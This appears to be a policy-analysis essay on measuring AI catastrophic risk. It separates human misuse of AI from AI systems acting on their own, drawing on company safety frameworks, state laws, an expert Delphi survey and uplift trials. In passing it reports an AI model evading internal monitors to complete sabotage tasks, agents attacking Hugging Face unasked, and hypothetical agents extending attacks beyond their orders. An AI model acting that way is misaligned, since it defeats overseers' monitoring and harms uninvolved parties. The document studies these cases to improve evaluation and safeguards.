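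Every version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it, although the names and definitions have changed. In version 3.1, the acceleration level requires that AI has been used to speed up progress substantially beyond historical rates. The automation level requires that AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company recommends stronger protection against theft for a model at the automation level.

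Version 3.1 does join the risks in another way, by putting AI research and misalignment in one domain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that the two have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. The levels within the domain remain distinct, so an announcement that a model had reached one would still identify what the model could do.

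The meaning of "autonomy" has also changed. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used the word for the *misuse* of AI systems that can act flexibly over long periods, such as one that acquires resources and runs copies of itself. The word did not refer to loss of control in that version, which listed misaligned AI as a possible later addition.

### Definitions in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to it in one of these ways:

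1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore distinguishes assistance from autonomous conduct, but it attaches them to different harms. It covers assistance with weapons and autonomous conduct in cyberattacks, so a person who carries out a cyberattack step by step with a chatbot's advice appears to fall outside both categories. The espionage campaign that used Claude would be hard to classify even if it had caused enough damage to qualify, because its operators approved the main steps.

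The law's clause on autonomous conduct doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the harm. It could cover a criminal who tells an agent to extort money from a hospital and then leaves it to work unsupervised, as well as an agent that extorts money without being told to. OpenAI's compliance document classifies autonomous crimes of this kind under loss of control, which it describes as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The criminal's agent fits that description poorly, because it did what the criminal wanted.

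SB 53 also contains a rough version of H, since it excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Applying this exclusion to a model's assistance requires some comparison with what people could find without AI. The exclusion has little bearing on autonomous conduct, where the model itself does the damage.

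The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 drew the line differently. It covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in either of two ways. The first was the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This clause did not specify whether a person or the AI did the work, so it covered both uplift and autonomy. The second clause was about autonomy alone, covering conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a serious enough crime if a person committed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments modelled on California's law.

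The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four risks that developers must assess. These are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control has its own definition, so a developer cannot cover it by assessing weapons uplift alone. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its compliance document.

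The Code's cyber category combines uplift and autonomy. It covers lower barriers for malicious actors, which is uplift, and "automated vulnerability discovery", which an autonomy test could measure. The Code also asks developers to consider a model's tendencies separately from its capabilities, a distinction that matters most for loss of control.

The laws and the company policies also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its highest cyber and biological tiers are worded almost the same as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical thresholds. An announcement that a model has reached one of these levels therefore needs to name both the document and the condition.

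### The case for joining them, and the case against

Two separate rules can leave a gap. If one covers advice to amateurs and the other covers attacks without human intervention, neither would cover a professional group that let an agent do 85% of an attack. In biology, work would not count as fully autonomous if an expert loaded the machines and corrected a few mistakes, even if the expert did nothing else. OpenAI's threshold would still cover that case if the threat was novel, because it also applies when a model enables an expert to create such a threat.

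Some security measures also reduce both risks. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove its safeguards and use whatever abilities it has. Google DeepMind notes that protection against such theft generally helps with both misuse and AI research risks. A company with evidence of either risk would have reason to strengthen this protection without waiting to learn which was greater.

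Monitoring is another shared safeguard, but Astra shows its limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI still found Astra less likely to violate restrictions overall. If monitoring weakens, a company has to rely more on safeguards specific to one risk, such as identity checks for customers or isolation for agents.

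The main argument against joint thresholds is that the two conditions need different tests. OpenAI used this argument in 2025 when it split its "Model Autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It said the evaluations for self-improvement were distinct from those for the other two. The same reasoning applies to its biological threshold, where one condition calls for a trial with experts and the other calls for a test of an AI system with laboratory equipment.

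Many safeguards differ too, as the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face incident showed. Google DeepMind requires different deployment measures for misuse and for AI research because harm can come from different uses of the model.

Joint thresholds also make forecasts harder to interpret, because the threshold is crossed as soon as either condition is met. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will enable experts to make novel weapons by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that it will complete the work alone by then. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

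$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.5)=0.75$$

The two probably aren't independent, since general progress in AI would advance both, so the true probability would be between 50% and 75%. That would put the median date for the joint threshold before the end of 2028. Someone who took it as the date for fully automated weapons production would be making a version of the dating error.

A company has reason to join the conditions mostly for deciding when to act, and to separate them for deciding what to test and which safeguards to add. It can therefore keep an "or" in the rule that triggers action, as long as it announces which condition the model met, which OpenAI could have done for Astra in one sentence.

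| Text | Uplift clause | Autonomy clause | Joined or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Helps novices create known threats | None | Uplift only |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Completes the cycle without human intervention | Joined |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Exploits unknown flaws, or runs a new kind of attack from a goal alone | Autonomy only |
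| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fivefold pace, which people with AI might reach | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Joined |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Helps people make known or novel weapons | None | Uplift only |
| Anthropic, AI research, 2026 | Dramatically accelerates research | Fully automates research | Joined (separate in 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, 3.1 | Uplift with high-impact attacks | None since version 3.0 | Uplift only |
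| Google DeepMind, AI research, 3.1 | Substantially accelerates progress | Automates any such team's work | Separate |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level assistance with weapons | Cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Separate clauses in one definition |
| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Weapons, whoever does the work | Crime without meaningful human intervention | Joined for weapons, autonomy only for crimes |
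| EU Code of Practice | Lower barriers to weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control; automated hacking | Loss of control separate, cyber joined |

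## Expert surveys that put both risks in one category

Some expert surveys combine misuse and harm from an AI system's own conduct in one category, as OpenAI's thresholds do with the word "or", and give that category a single probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. One of its categories, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers both weapons development and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. On average, the experts gave this category a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from people misusing AI and how much from AI systems acting without being asked.

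### How the experts reached 21.5%

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as usual, and again assuming that those bodies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

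Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. So 21.5% is the chance of meeting at least one threshold, not specifically of a million deaths. One expert commented that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years. Someone who reasons this way could rate a catastrophe as very likely while expecting only that today's cybercrime will continue.

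The percentages are also beliefs with no track record of accuracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### What the category contains

The definition of dangerous capabilities lists eight abilities, including deception, cyber-offence, AI development, weapons and self-proliferation. It also lists three possible causes of harm: "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". An uplift trial could inform the part about people making weapons, and an autonomy test could inform the part about self-proliferation. An expert who had seen only one kind of evidence would still have had to give one answer for the whole category.

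Two other categories cover much of the same ground.

| Category | Who intends the harm | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A person | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | Usually nobody | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | A person or nobody | 21.5% | 12% |

Self-proliferation appears in the definitions of both misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks have their own category but also appear in the definition of dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues offer a rule in a footnote for telling these last two categories apart. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. They admit that the two overlap in practice, and that an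 AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The definitions that the experts saw don't include this rule. Yet in the study's supplement, Saeri and colleagues describe the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) helps explain the overlap. Chin, who also co-authored the Delphi study, separates a hazard (a potential source of harm) from the event it leads to and the consequences. A model's ability to help with weapons is a hazard, and the release of a weapon is an event. "Dangerous capabilities" names a hazard and "weapons and cyberattacks" names a kind of event, so a single catastrophe can easily involve both.

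The ratings suggest that experts didn't read the definitions literally. They rated dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. If dangerous capabilities included everything in the other two categories, catastrophes caused by misalignment without any misuse could account for at most the half-point difference. But experts rated misalignment at about 17%, so nearly all of that would have to come from events that also involved misuse. Few of them can have meant this. They probably interpreted the categories more narrowly and in different ways. The groups also differed, with 120 experts claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. The confidence intervals were about ten points wide, so the half-point difference means very little.

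The effect of safeguards is just as hard to interpret. Pragmatic efforts lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, but Saeri and colleagues described those efforts only briefly and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have imagined identity checks for customers, and another better isolation of agents inside AI companies. A government that wanted this reduction wouldn't know which to require, although the combined rating could still help it decide how well companies should protect their models from theft.

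### How the International AI Safety Report divides the risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, separates misuse from malfunction. It lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code. A third group, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

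"Loss of control" there refers narrowly to AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because OpenAI contained them. The incident fits better under reliability, where Bengio and colleagues warn that people have less chance to intervene before an agent's failure causes harm. Evidence on unintended harm therefore appears in both parts of the chapter on malfunctions.

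Bengio and colleagues introduce time horizons in the chapter on capabilities, before they discuss any particular risk. This placement is sensible because a longer horizon could matter for misuse or for loss of control, and an argument about either risk needs its own premise linking the horizon to that risk. They also warn in that chapter that a model's accuracy when working alone doesn't reliably predict how well a person and the model do together.

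An earlier update in the *International AI Safety Report* series (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) also discusses time horizons under capabilities. Its chapter on risks has separate headings for biology, cyberattacks and the control of AI systems, but it doesn't always match the evidence to the risk. To support the claim that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons, it cites o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test. The model took that test alone, and novices with AI help later scored well below it. The update does acknowledge that the evidence is limited and contested.

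Its treatment of cyberattacks is more careful. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in a large body of code. They add that AI systems were still poor at carrying out whole attacks without guidance, so people and AI working together were the main near-term threat. This shows readers which result concerned AI alone and why it mattered for misuse. Separate headings for the two risks make such an explanation easier to write but don't guarantee that a report will include one.

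### Adding risks that overlap

Someone with separate estimates for misuse and for a system's own conduct may want to combine them. Suppose that, over some period, the chance of a catastrophe involving misuse is 2%, and the chance of one involving the system's own conduct is 1%. Some events involve both, as when a criminal sets an agent on one company and it goes on to attack others that the criminal never named. If the chance of such a mixed catastrophe is 0.6%, it is already part of both estimates, and adding them counts it twice. The correct total comes from

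$$P(M \text{ or } L) = P(M) + P(L) - P(M \text{ and } L)$$

where M is a catastrophe involving misuse and L is one involving the system's own conduct. The total is 2% + 1% − 0.6%, or 2.4%. Simple addition gives 3%, which is a quarter too high.

Without an estimate of the overlap, the total could be anywhere from 2% to 3%. It is 2% if every catastrophe caused by the system's own conduct also involves misuse, and 3% if no catastrophe involves both. If the two risks were independent, the overlap would be only 0.02% and the total 2.98%, but general progress in AI probably makes both more likely.

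The Delphi figures, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, leave a much wider range. A single forecaster who gave both figures could consistently put the chance of at least one such catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to 42.5%, the sum of the two. Adding up all 24 risks in the survey gives an impossible total of at least 180%, because experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

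All the experts were also asked to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared in 26.8% of the selections and dangerous capabilities in 21.6%, so the share of experts who chose at least one of the two must be between 26.8% and 48.4%. An analyst with the individual answers could count how many experts chose both. But the overlap between two possible catastrophes is itself a forecast, so someone has to ask the experts for it.

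### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can avoid adding overlapping outcomes and still use one piece of evidence twice. The standard way to revise a probability is to multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

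A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If a test result has a likelihood ratio of 3, the new odds are 3 to 99, and the probability is 3/102, or 2.9%. A forecaster who counts the same result again, as if it were independent evidence, gets odds of 9 to 99 and a probability of 8.3%, nearly triple what the evidence supports.

People who count the same evidence twice rarely notice, because it tends to reappear in another form. An official might raise an estimate after seeing METR's time horizons, and then raise it again after reading that many experts are worried. If the experts were worried because of the time horizons, their opinion adds little, though it might still reflect their knowledge of how agents behave in practice. The official should then use a likelihood ratio that covers only what the survey adds to the trend. If that ratio were 1.2, the odds would rise from 3:99 to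 3.6:99, a probability of 3.5%.

In the Delphi study's category for weapons and cyberattacks, one expert cited METR's work on task length and argued that, if the trend continued, agents would be able to overcome any solvable security challenge within five years. In the category for misalignment, an expert predicted that by 2030 models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours alone, which would allow sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both experts based their worry about cyberattacks on the length of task that AI can complete alone, so a reader who treated the two ratings as separate reasons to fear such attacks could easily count the trend twice. These two comments don't show how common this reasoning was.

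A forecaster can legitimately use the same trend once for each risk, because a longer horizon can raise both, though not necessarily by the same amount. But if the trend is misleading, the forecaster should expect both estimates to be wrong.

Agreement among the 120 experts is also weaker evidence than agreement among 120 independent judgments, because from the second round onwards the experts could read one another's reasons before revising their ratings. This helps people correct misunderstandings, which is one purpose of a Delphi study, but it also means that a persuasive argument can spread through the whole group.

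### What a single figure can hide

Combining the two risks can also hide a change. Suppose a government repeats a survey after a year in which AI companies introduced strict identity checks for customers and gave their internal agents far more freedom. The results below are invented.

| | Misuse | System's own conduct | Both in one event | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
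| Second year | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The risk of misuse fell by 40%, while the risk from the systems' own conduct rose by 80%. An official who saw only the last column might conclude that the identity checks had failed, demand stricter checks on customers, and do nothing about the internal agents.

Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating their survey as AI improves. If they kept the dangerous capabilities category unchanged, a steady rating could hide a change like this one.

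### When one figure is the right one

A survey question about all AI-related deaths can properly cover both risks when a decision depends on the total. A government comparing AI with pandemics, or an insurer setting aside money for claims, may want to know how many people AI could kill, whether or not anybody intended the deaths.

Estimates of *expected* deaths are easier to combine than probabilities. Forecasters can add the expected deaths from different causes, even related ones, if they assign each death to only one cause. A connection between the causes makes a very bad year more likely but doesn't change the average.

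It is safer to ask experts for a total directly than to add up their answers about separate risks. The question then has to specify several things:

1. The kind of harm, with a number. "More than a million deaths" is clearer than a choice between deaths, dollars and damage to democracy.
2. Whether the number applies to a single event or to everything that happens in the period. The expert who counted $20 billion a year was adding up many small crimes.
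3. What makes a death AI-related. It could mean a death that would not have happened without AI, or any death in which AI played some part. The second meaning would include a murderer who asked a chatbot for directions.
4. The period, and the safeguards that experts should assume.
5. That an event involving both misuse and the system's own conduct counts once.

Researchers can ask for the total and also learn its parts. In the invented example, the chance of a catastrophe involving only misuse is 1.4%, the chance of one involving only the system's own conduct is 0.4%, and the chance of one involving both is 0.6%. If at most one catastrophe can occur in the period, these outcomes don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to the correct total of 2.4%.

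Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, two of which would be especially useful in such a breakdown: whether anyone intends the harm, and whether it comes from people, AI or a combination. But Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as intentional and human from the start. If a survey did the same, experts couldn't record the risk of an AI system making a weapon without being asked, so they should be free to choose the intent and source themselves.

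Saeri and colleagues explain that finer categories would have been too much work for the participants, and splitting all 24 risks by intent would have doubled the number of severity ratings. The researchers could have limited the extra work to the one category that explicitly names both malicious people and misaligned systems as causes. After assigning points to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, each expert could have divided those points among misuse, the system's own conduct, and a combination of the two.

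## How to report and combine the two kinds of evidence

Experts can divide a probability between misuse and an AI system's own conduct only if the studies they rely on separate uplift from autonomy. Researchers therefore have to separate the two when they design a study, and forecasters and officials have to keep them separate when they use its results.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests two questions for interpreting an AI safety evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Batalis gives the example of a model that can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. That result is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The essay covers evaluations in general and doesn't discuss uplift and autonomy, so researchers need more specific rules for studies that measure either one.

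### Test people and AI on the same tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing a person alone, a person with AI, and the AI alone. Without the test of a person alone, evaluators may mistake something anyone could do with a search engine for a dangerous new ability. Testing a person with AI shows what people achieve in practice. Testing the AI alone shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output, and it helps explain a disappointing result from the person with AI.

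| Person alone (H) | Person with AI (T) | AI alone (A) | Likely explanation | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | People don't hand over the task, or can't | Teach some participants to delegate |
| Low | High | Low | The AI is a good adviser | Find out which advice makes the difference |
| Low | High | High | People may only be relaying the AI's work | Check the chat records |
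| High | High | High | The AI mainly saves time, if it helps at all | Compare times and costs |
| Low | Low | Low | The task is too hard for this AI with these tools | Repeat with newer models and better tools |

The three results are comparable only if researchers use the same tasks, scoring, model version and software tools for all three. They also have to let participants hand the whole task to the model, as an attacker could, and record how many do.

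*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking participants' use of the AI with activity logs or screen recordings, and estimating two effects, one for everyone who received access to the AI and one for the people who used it as intended. The first is closer to what happens when a company releases a model to the public, while the second is probably closer to what a determined attacker would gain.

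*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that researchers should measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. It warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study, but comes close to doing so when it infers from a computer-based study and a laboratory trial that uplift may be much greater in digital work than in physical work. The inference is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks, participants and measures of success.

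The AI-alone condition is cheap for computer tasks because it needs no volunteers, but laboratory tasks require a robot or a technician.

### What 527 people with attack plans could not show

The uplift study by Gupta and colleagues is one of the largest so far, but it had no AI-alone condition. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 one-person "red teams", although the group sizes they list add up to 531. About a third had the model from the start, a third never had it, and the rest used it only to revise their plans. Technical and operational experts rated each plan four to six times.

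Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for "material" uplift. The model had to improve plans on at least one measure by at least 10% of the rating scale, and the improvement had to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This had to hold both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

The experts also rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical conversations, 68% of radiological ones, 26% of nuclear ones and 19% of biological ones. The chemical and radiological instructions were about equally good by this measure, but the study confirmed material uplift in only one of the two fields.

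An AI-alone condition could have helped explain the difference. If the model wrote much better chemical plans by itself than participants wrote with it, they were probably using it badly. If its plans were no better, good instructions were probably not enough to produce a good plan.

The strict standard also increases the risk of missing a real effect. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Another limitation is that the chances of success are experts' estimates, because nobody carried out the plans.

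Amazon added safeguards and repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good use of an uplift study, because the company measured misuse and then tested safeguards against it. The study provides no evidence about what the model would do without instructions.

### State the limits next to the result

A summary of a study should include five details:

1. **The population**, including people's expertise and their experience with AI. A beginner may gain an ability they lacked, while an expert may mostly save time.
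2. **The model and its date**, with the exact version and the safeguards that were active. Without the date, readers may apply an old result to a much stronger model.
3. **The tools.** An agent with specialist software can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window.
4. **The comparison.** "Without AI" could mean the internet of 2021 or today's search engines with AI summaries.
5. **The smallest effect the study could reliably detect.** Readers need this to interpret a null result.

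*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a one-sentence template that covers the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the size of the effect and the study period. It doesn't ask for a result for AI alone. Here is an invented summary that adds one:

> Among 240 people with no laboratory training, 9% of those with a chatbot from March 2026 completed the task within two weeks, compared with 5% of those with web search alone. The difference was 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +11). The trial had a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. With the same software tools, the chatbot's model completed the task alone in 18 of 30 runs.

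Readers can see that large gains are unlikely, smaller ones are still possible, and people left much of the model's ability unused. Without the last sentence, the study would look far more reassuring.

Researchers disagree about how strong the statistical evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects because false alarms from early studies can set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues accept 0.05 because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, a trial needs about 80 people per group at the 0.05 threshold and about 120 at 0.005.

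Both standards have a use. A company can reasonably add a cheap safeguard on weaker evidence than a researcher needs before announcing that AI enables beginners to make weapons. If a study gives the exact p-value and the confidence interval, readers can apply either standard.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* contains 28 criteria for how companies describe chemical and biological tests of AI models. To meet them, companies have to name the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI ability that would enable it. They also have to explain what result would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In one sample answer, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting rules out expert-level skill, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. Even a low score wouldn't rule out uplift, since the model could still be a good adviser.

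The standard covers the quality of reporting, so a company can meet every criterion by fully describing a flawed test. It offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies. It also describes threats in terms of an attacker, which doesn't suit harm that nobody intended.

### Write forecasts as separate questions

Forecasters should give misuse and the system's own conduct separate questions and dates, because the two can change at different rates. For cyberattacks, they could ask:

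- By the end of 2028, will an attack that a person ordered, and in which an AI agent did most of the work, cause at least $1 billion in damage?
- By the end of 2028, will an attack that an AI agent carried out without anyone requesting it cause at least $1 billion in damage?

A forecaster can use the trend in what agents do alone as evidence once for each question. The first question, about attacks that people order, also depends on how many people would attempt one and whether the agent would comply. The second, about agents acting unasked, also depends on how often they do so and how well companies contain them. Each question needs a rule for cases in which investigators can't find out whether anyone gave the order.

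Forecasters should then write out each linking premise with a probability. The briefing in the opening section claims that a person with no scientific training will be able to make a biological weapon with AI help by early 2028. To make this precise, suppose it means one beginner in ten could. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
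|---|---|
| The length of software task that agents complete alone keeps growing at the current rate | 0.7 |
| Agents become similarly capable at the computer work for such a weapon | 0.5 |
| Beginners can get such an agent, and it complies | 0.4 |
| Enough of them hand over the planning or follow the agent's plan | 0.6 |
| At least one in ten then completes the laboratory work | 0.2 |

The probabilities multiply to 1.7%. Someone who thinks the laboratory work is easy might put the last premise at 0.6 and get 5%, while someone who thinks it is very hard might put it at 0.05 and get 0.4%. That disagreement changes the answer twelvefold, so they would learn more from a new laboratory trial than from another measurement of software tasks.

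This method can understate a danger because a long list of premises describes only one way for it to happen. For example, a model that works poorly on its own could still coach beginners well. If other routes add 2 percentage points, the total is about 4%, with a range of roughly 2% to 7%.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar method with real estimates. The model combines six quantities:

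- the number of people of each type
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would still stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti models a future AI system that helps with attack plans and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are very wide, 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

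The 10 points are a value of T − H, so an uplift trial could measure them directly. In the 2026 laboratory trial, the upper limit was about seven points, for older models and somewhat different tasks. But Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of people without a specialist doctorate who attempt an attack, an effect that no uplift trial measures. Each group's contribution to the risk is proportional to its rate of attempts, so this assumption alone doubles the contribution of everyone except the specialists. Righetti lists the assumption separately, so readers can find and replace it.

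Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing some of this judgment with a statistical estimate of how AI-alone results relate to uplift. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests, then run new trials with people only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. There is too little data to do this so far. Their review lists nine published uplift ratios, between 0.94 and 2.5, from four different kinds of task, and four of the nine evaluations don't give the number of participants.

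Each of these proposals covers part of the procedure:

| Proposal | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Reporting of chemical and biological tests on models | Quality of the tests, full rules for uplift studies, harm nobody intends |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Randomized trials with people, in any field | Tests of AI alone |
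| Gupta and colleagues | Attack planning by non-experts, with a rule for what counts as uplift | AI alone, carrying out the plans |
| Righetti | Converting uplift into a yearly risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers | States, other weapons, the system's own conduct |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | All three conditions, sample sizes and measures of uplift | Harm that no user intends |
| Batalis | Interpreting evaluations | Study design, uplift versus autonomy |

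### The ministerial briefing, rewritten

A policy message should name the actor, the task and the safeguard that the evidence supports. Naming the actor shows whether the message is about a beginner, a professional group or a company whose agents act without being asked. Naming the task keeps readers from applying a software result to laboratory work. An official who knows the actor and the task can check whether the proposed safeguard would affect that actor.

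With the invented probabilities above, the briefing's opening sentence, which contained the dating error, could read:

> Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete alone with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months. We estimate about a 4% chance (range 2% to 7%) that by early 2028 one in ten beginners could make a biological weapon with AI help. The main uncertainty is the laboratory work.

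The trend survives, though only for software. The confident date does not, because these premises make success by early 2028 unlikely.

Next, the briefing took comfort from a laboratory trial and concluded that agents acting by themselves were not yet a worry in biology. Using the 2026 trial as the example, the official could write:

> In a trial with 153 beginners, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve success at laboratory tasks. A fivefold gain is unlikely, but a twofold gain remains possible. The trial did not test newer models or agents working alone.

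Some of the comfort survives, for beginners with those older chatbots. The conclusion about agents does not.

The closing sentence averaged the two findings and called the risk "moderate and rising". An average of a doubling time and a difference in success rates has no meaning, so this sentence needs the most change:

> These findings concern different risks, so we give no combined rating. To protect against beginners seeking biological weapons, AI companies should keep their safeguards and repeat the trial with newer models. Agents that can do longer software tasks could cause more damage if they act without instructions, so companies should isolate and monitor the agents they run. We do not yet know how often agents act without instructions.

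The new version omits "moderate" and uses "rising" only to describe what agents can do in software. It also includes two requests for the minister to make of companies, which the original lacked.

### If people delegate everything

Agents may soon be so easy to use that almost everyone hands them the whole task. T would then be close to A, and a separate trial with people would add little information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that more autonomous systems may change how people work with AI in ways that can't be fully anticipated. People may eventually hand over physical work too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, in which AI agents control a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand.

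Even if a person delegated the whole task to an agent, uplift would be the agent's success rate minus the person's unaided success rate (A − H), not A. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time. A beginner who could never do the task alone gains 75 percentage points, while a professional who already succeeds 70% of the time gains five. A government would need H to know whether the agent enables new attackers or slightly improves existing ones, and would also need to know whether the agent complies with harmful requests. Harm that somebody ordered would still be different from harm that nobody wanted, even under full delegation.

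The objection is mostly right about computer tasks that people can easily hand to an agent that complies. In such a field, evaluators could stop testing people with AI once several trials had found T within about five points of A for both beginners and professionals. They would have to resume testing if the safeguards or tools changed. The gap in the virology study was 16 points, much too large to meet that standard.

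### If ministers need one simple message

The rewritten briefing is about twice as long as the original, and a minister has little time. An official might reasonably fear that two estimates with several conditions will lead to no action.

A message can be simple without merging the risks. For example, "Check who is using the most capable models, and contain the agents that companies run themselves" names a safeguard for each danger. Righetti also reduces a complicated analysis to a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which is easy to repeat because it concerns a single, clearly described threat. The premises and ranges can go in an annex for the people who design the policy.

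This objection is partly right. A combined figure is appropriate when a decision depends on total harm, and an urgent warning may attract more attention than a careful one. To measure the drawbacks of keeping the risks separate, researchers could randomly give officials either a short briefing that combines them or a longer one that separates them, then ask which safeguards they would fund and why. If readers of the longer version chose no better, the case for separating the risks in short briefings would be much weaker.

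### If a person starts what an agent carries further

Some harm involves both misuse and loss of control, as when a criminal's agent breaks into one company on request and then attacks its suppliers unasked. If investigators record the whole event as only one of these, they leave out either what the agent did unasked or the criminal's role.

Investigators can avoid this by recording who intended each stage and who carried it out:

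| Stage | Who intended it | Who did the work | Evidence that helps predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company | Criminal | Criminal | Criminals' past choices of target |
| Breaking in | Criminal | Agent | Success rate alone, and willingness to comply |
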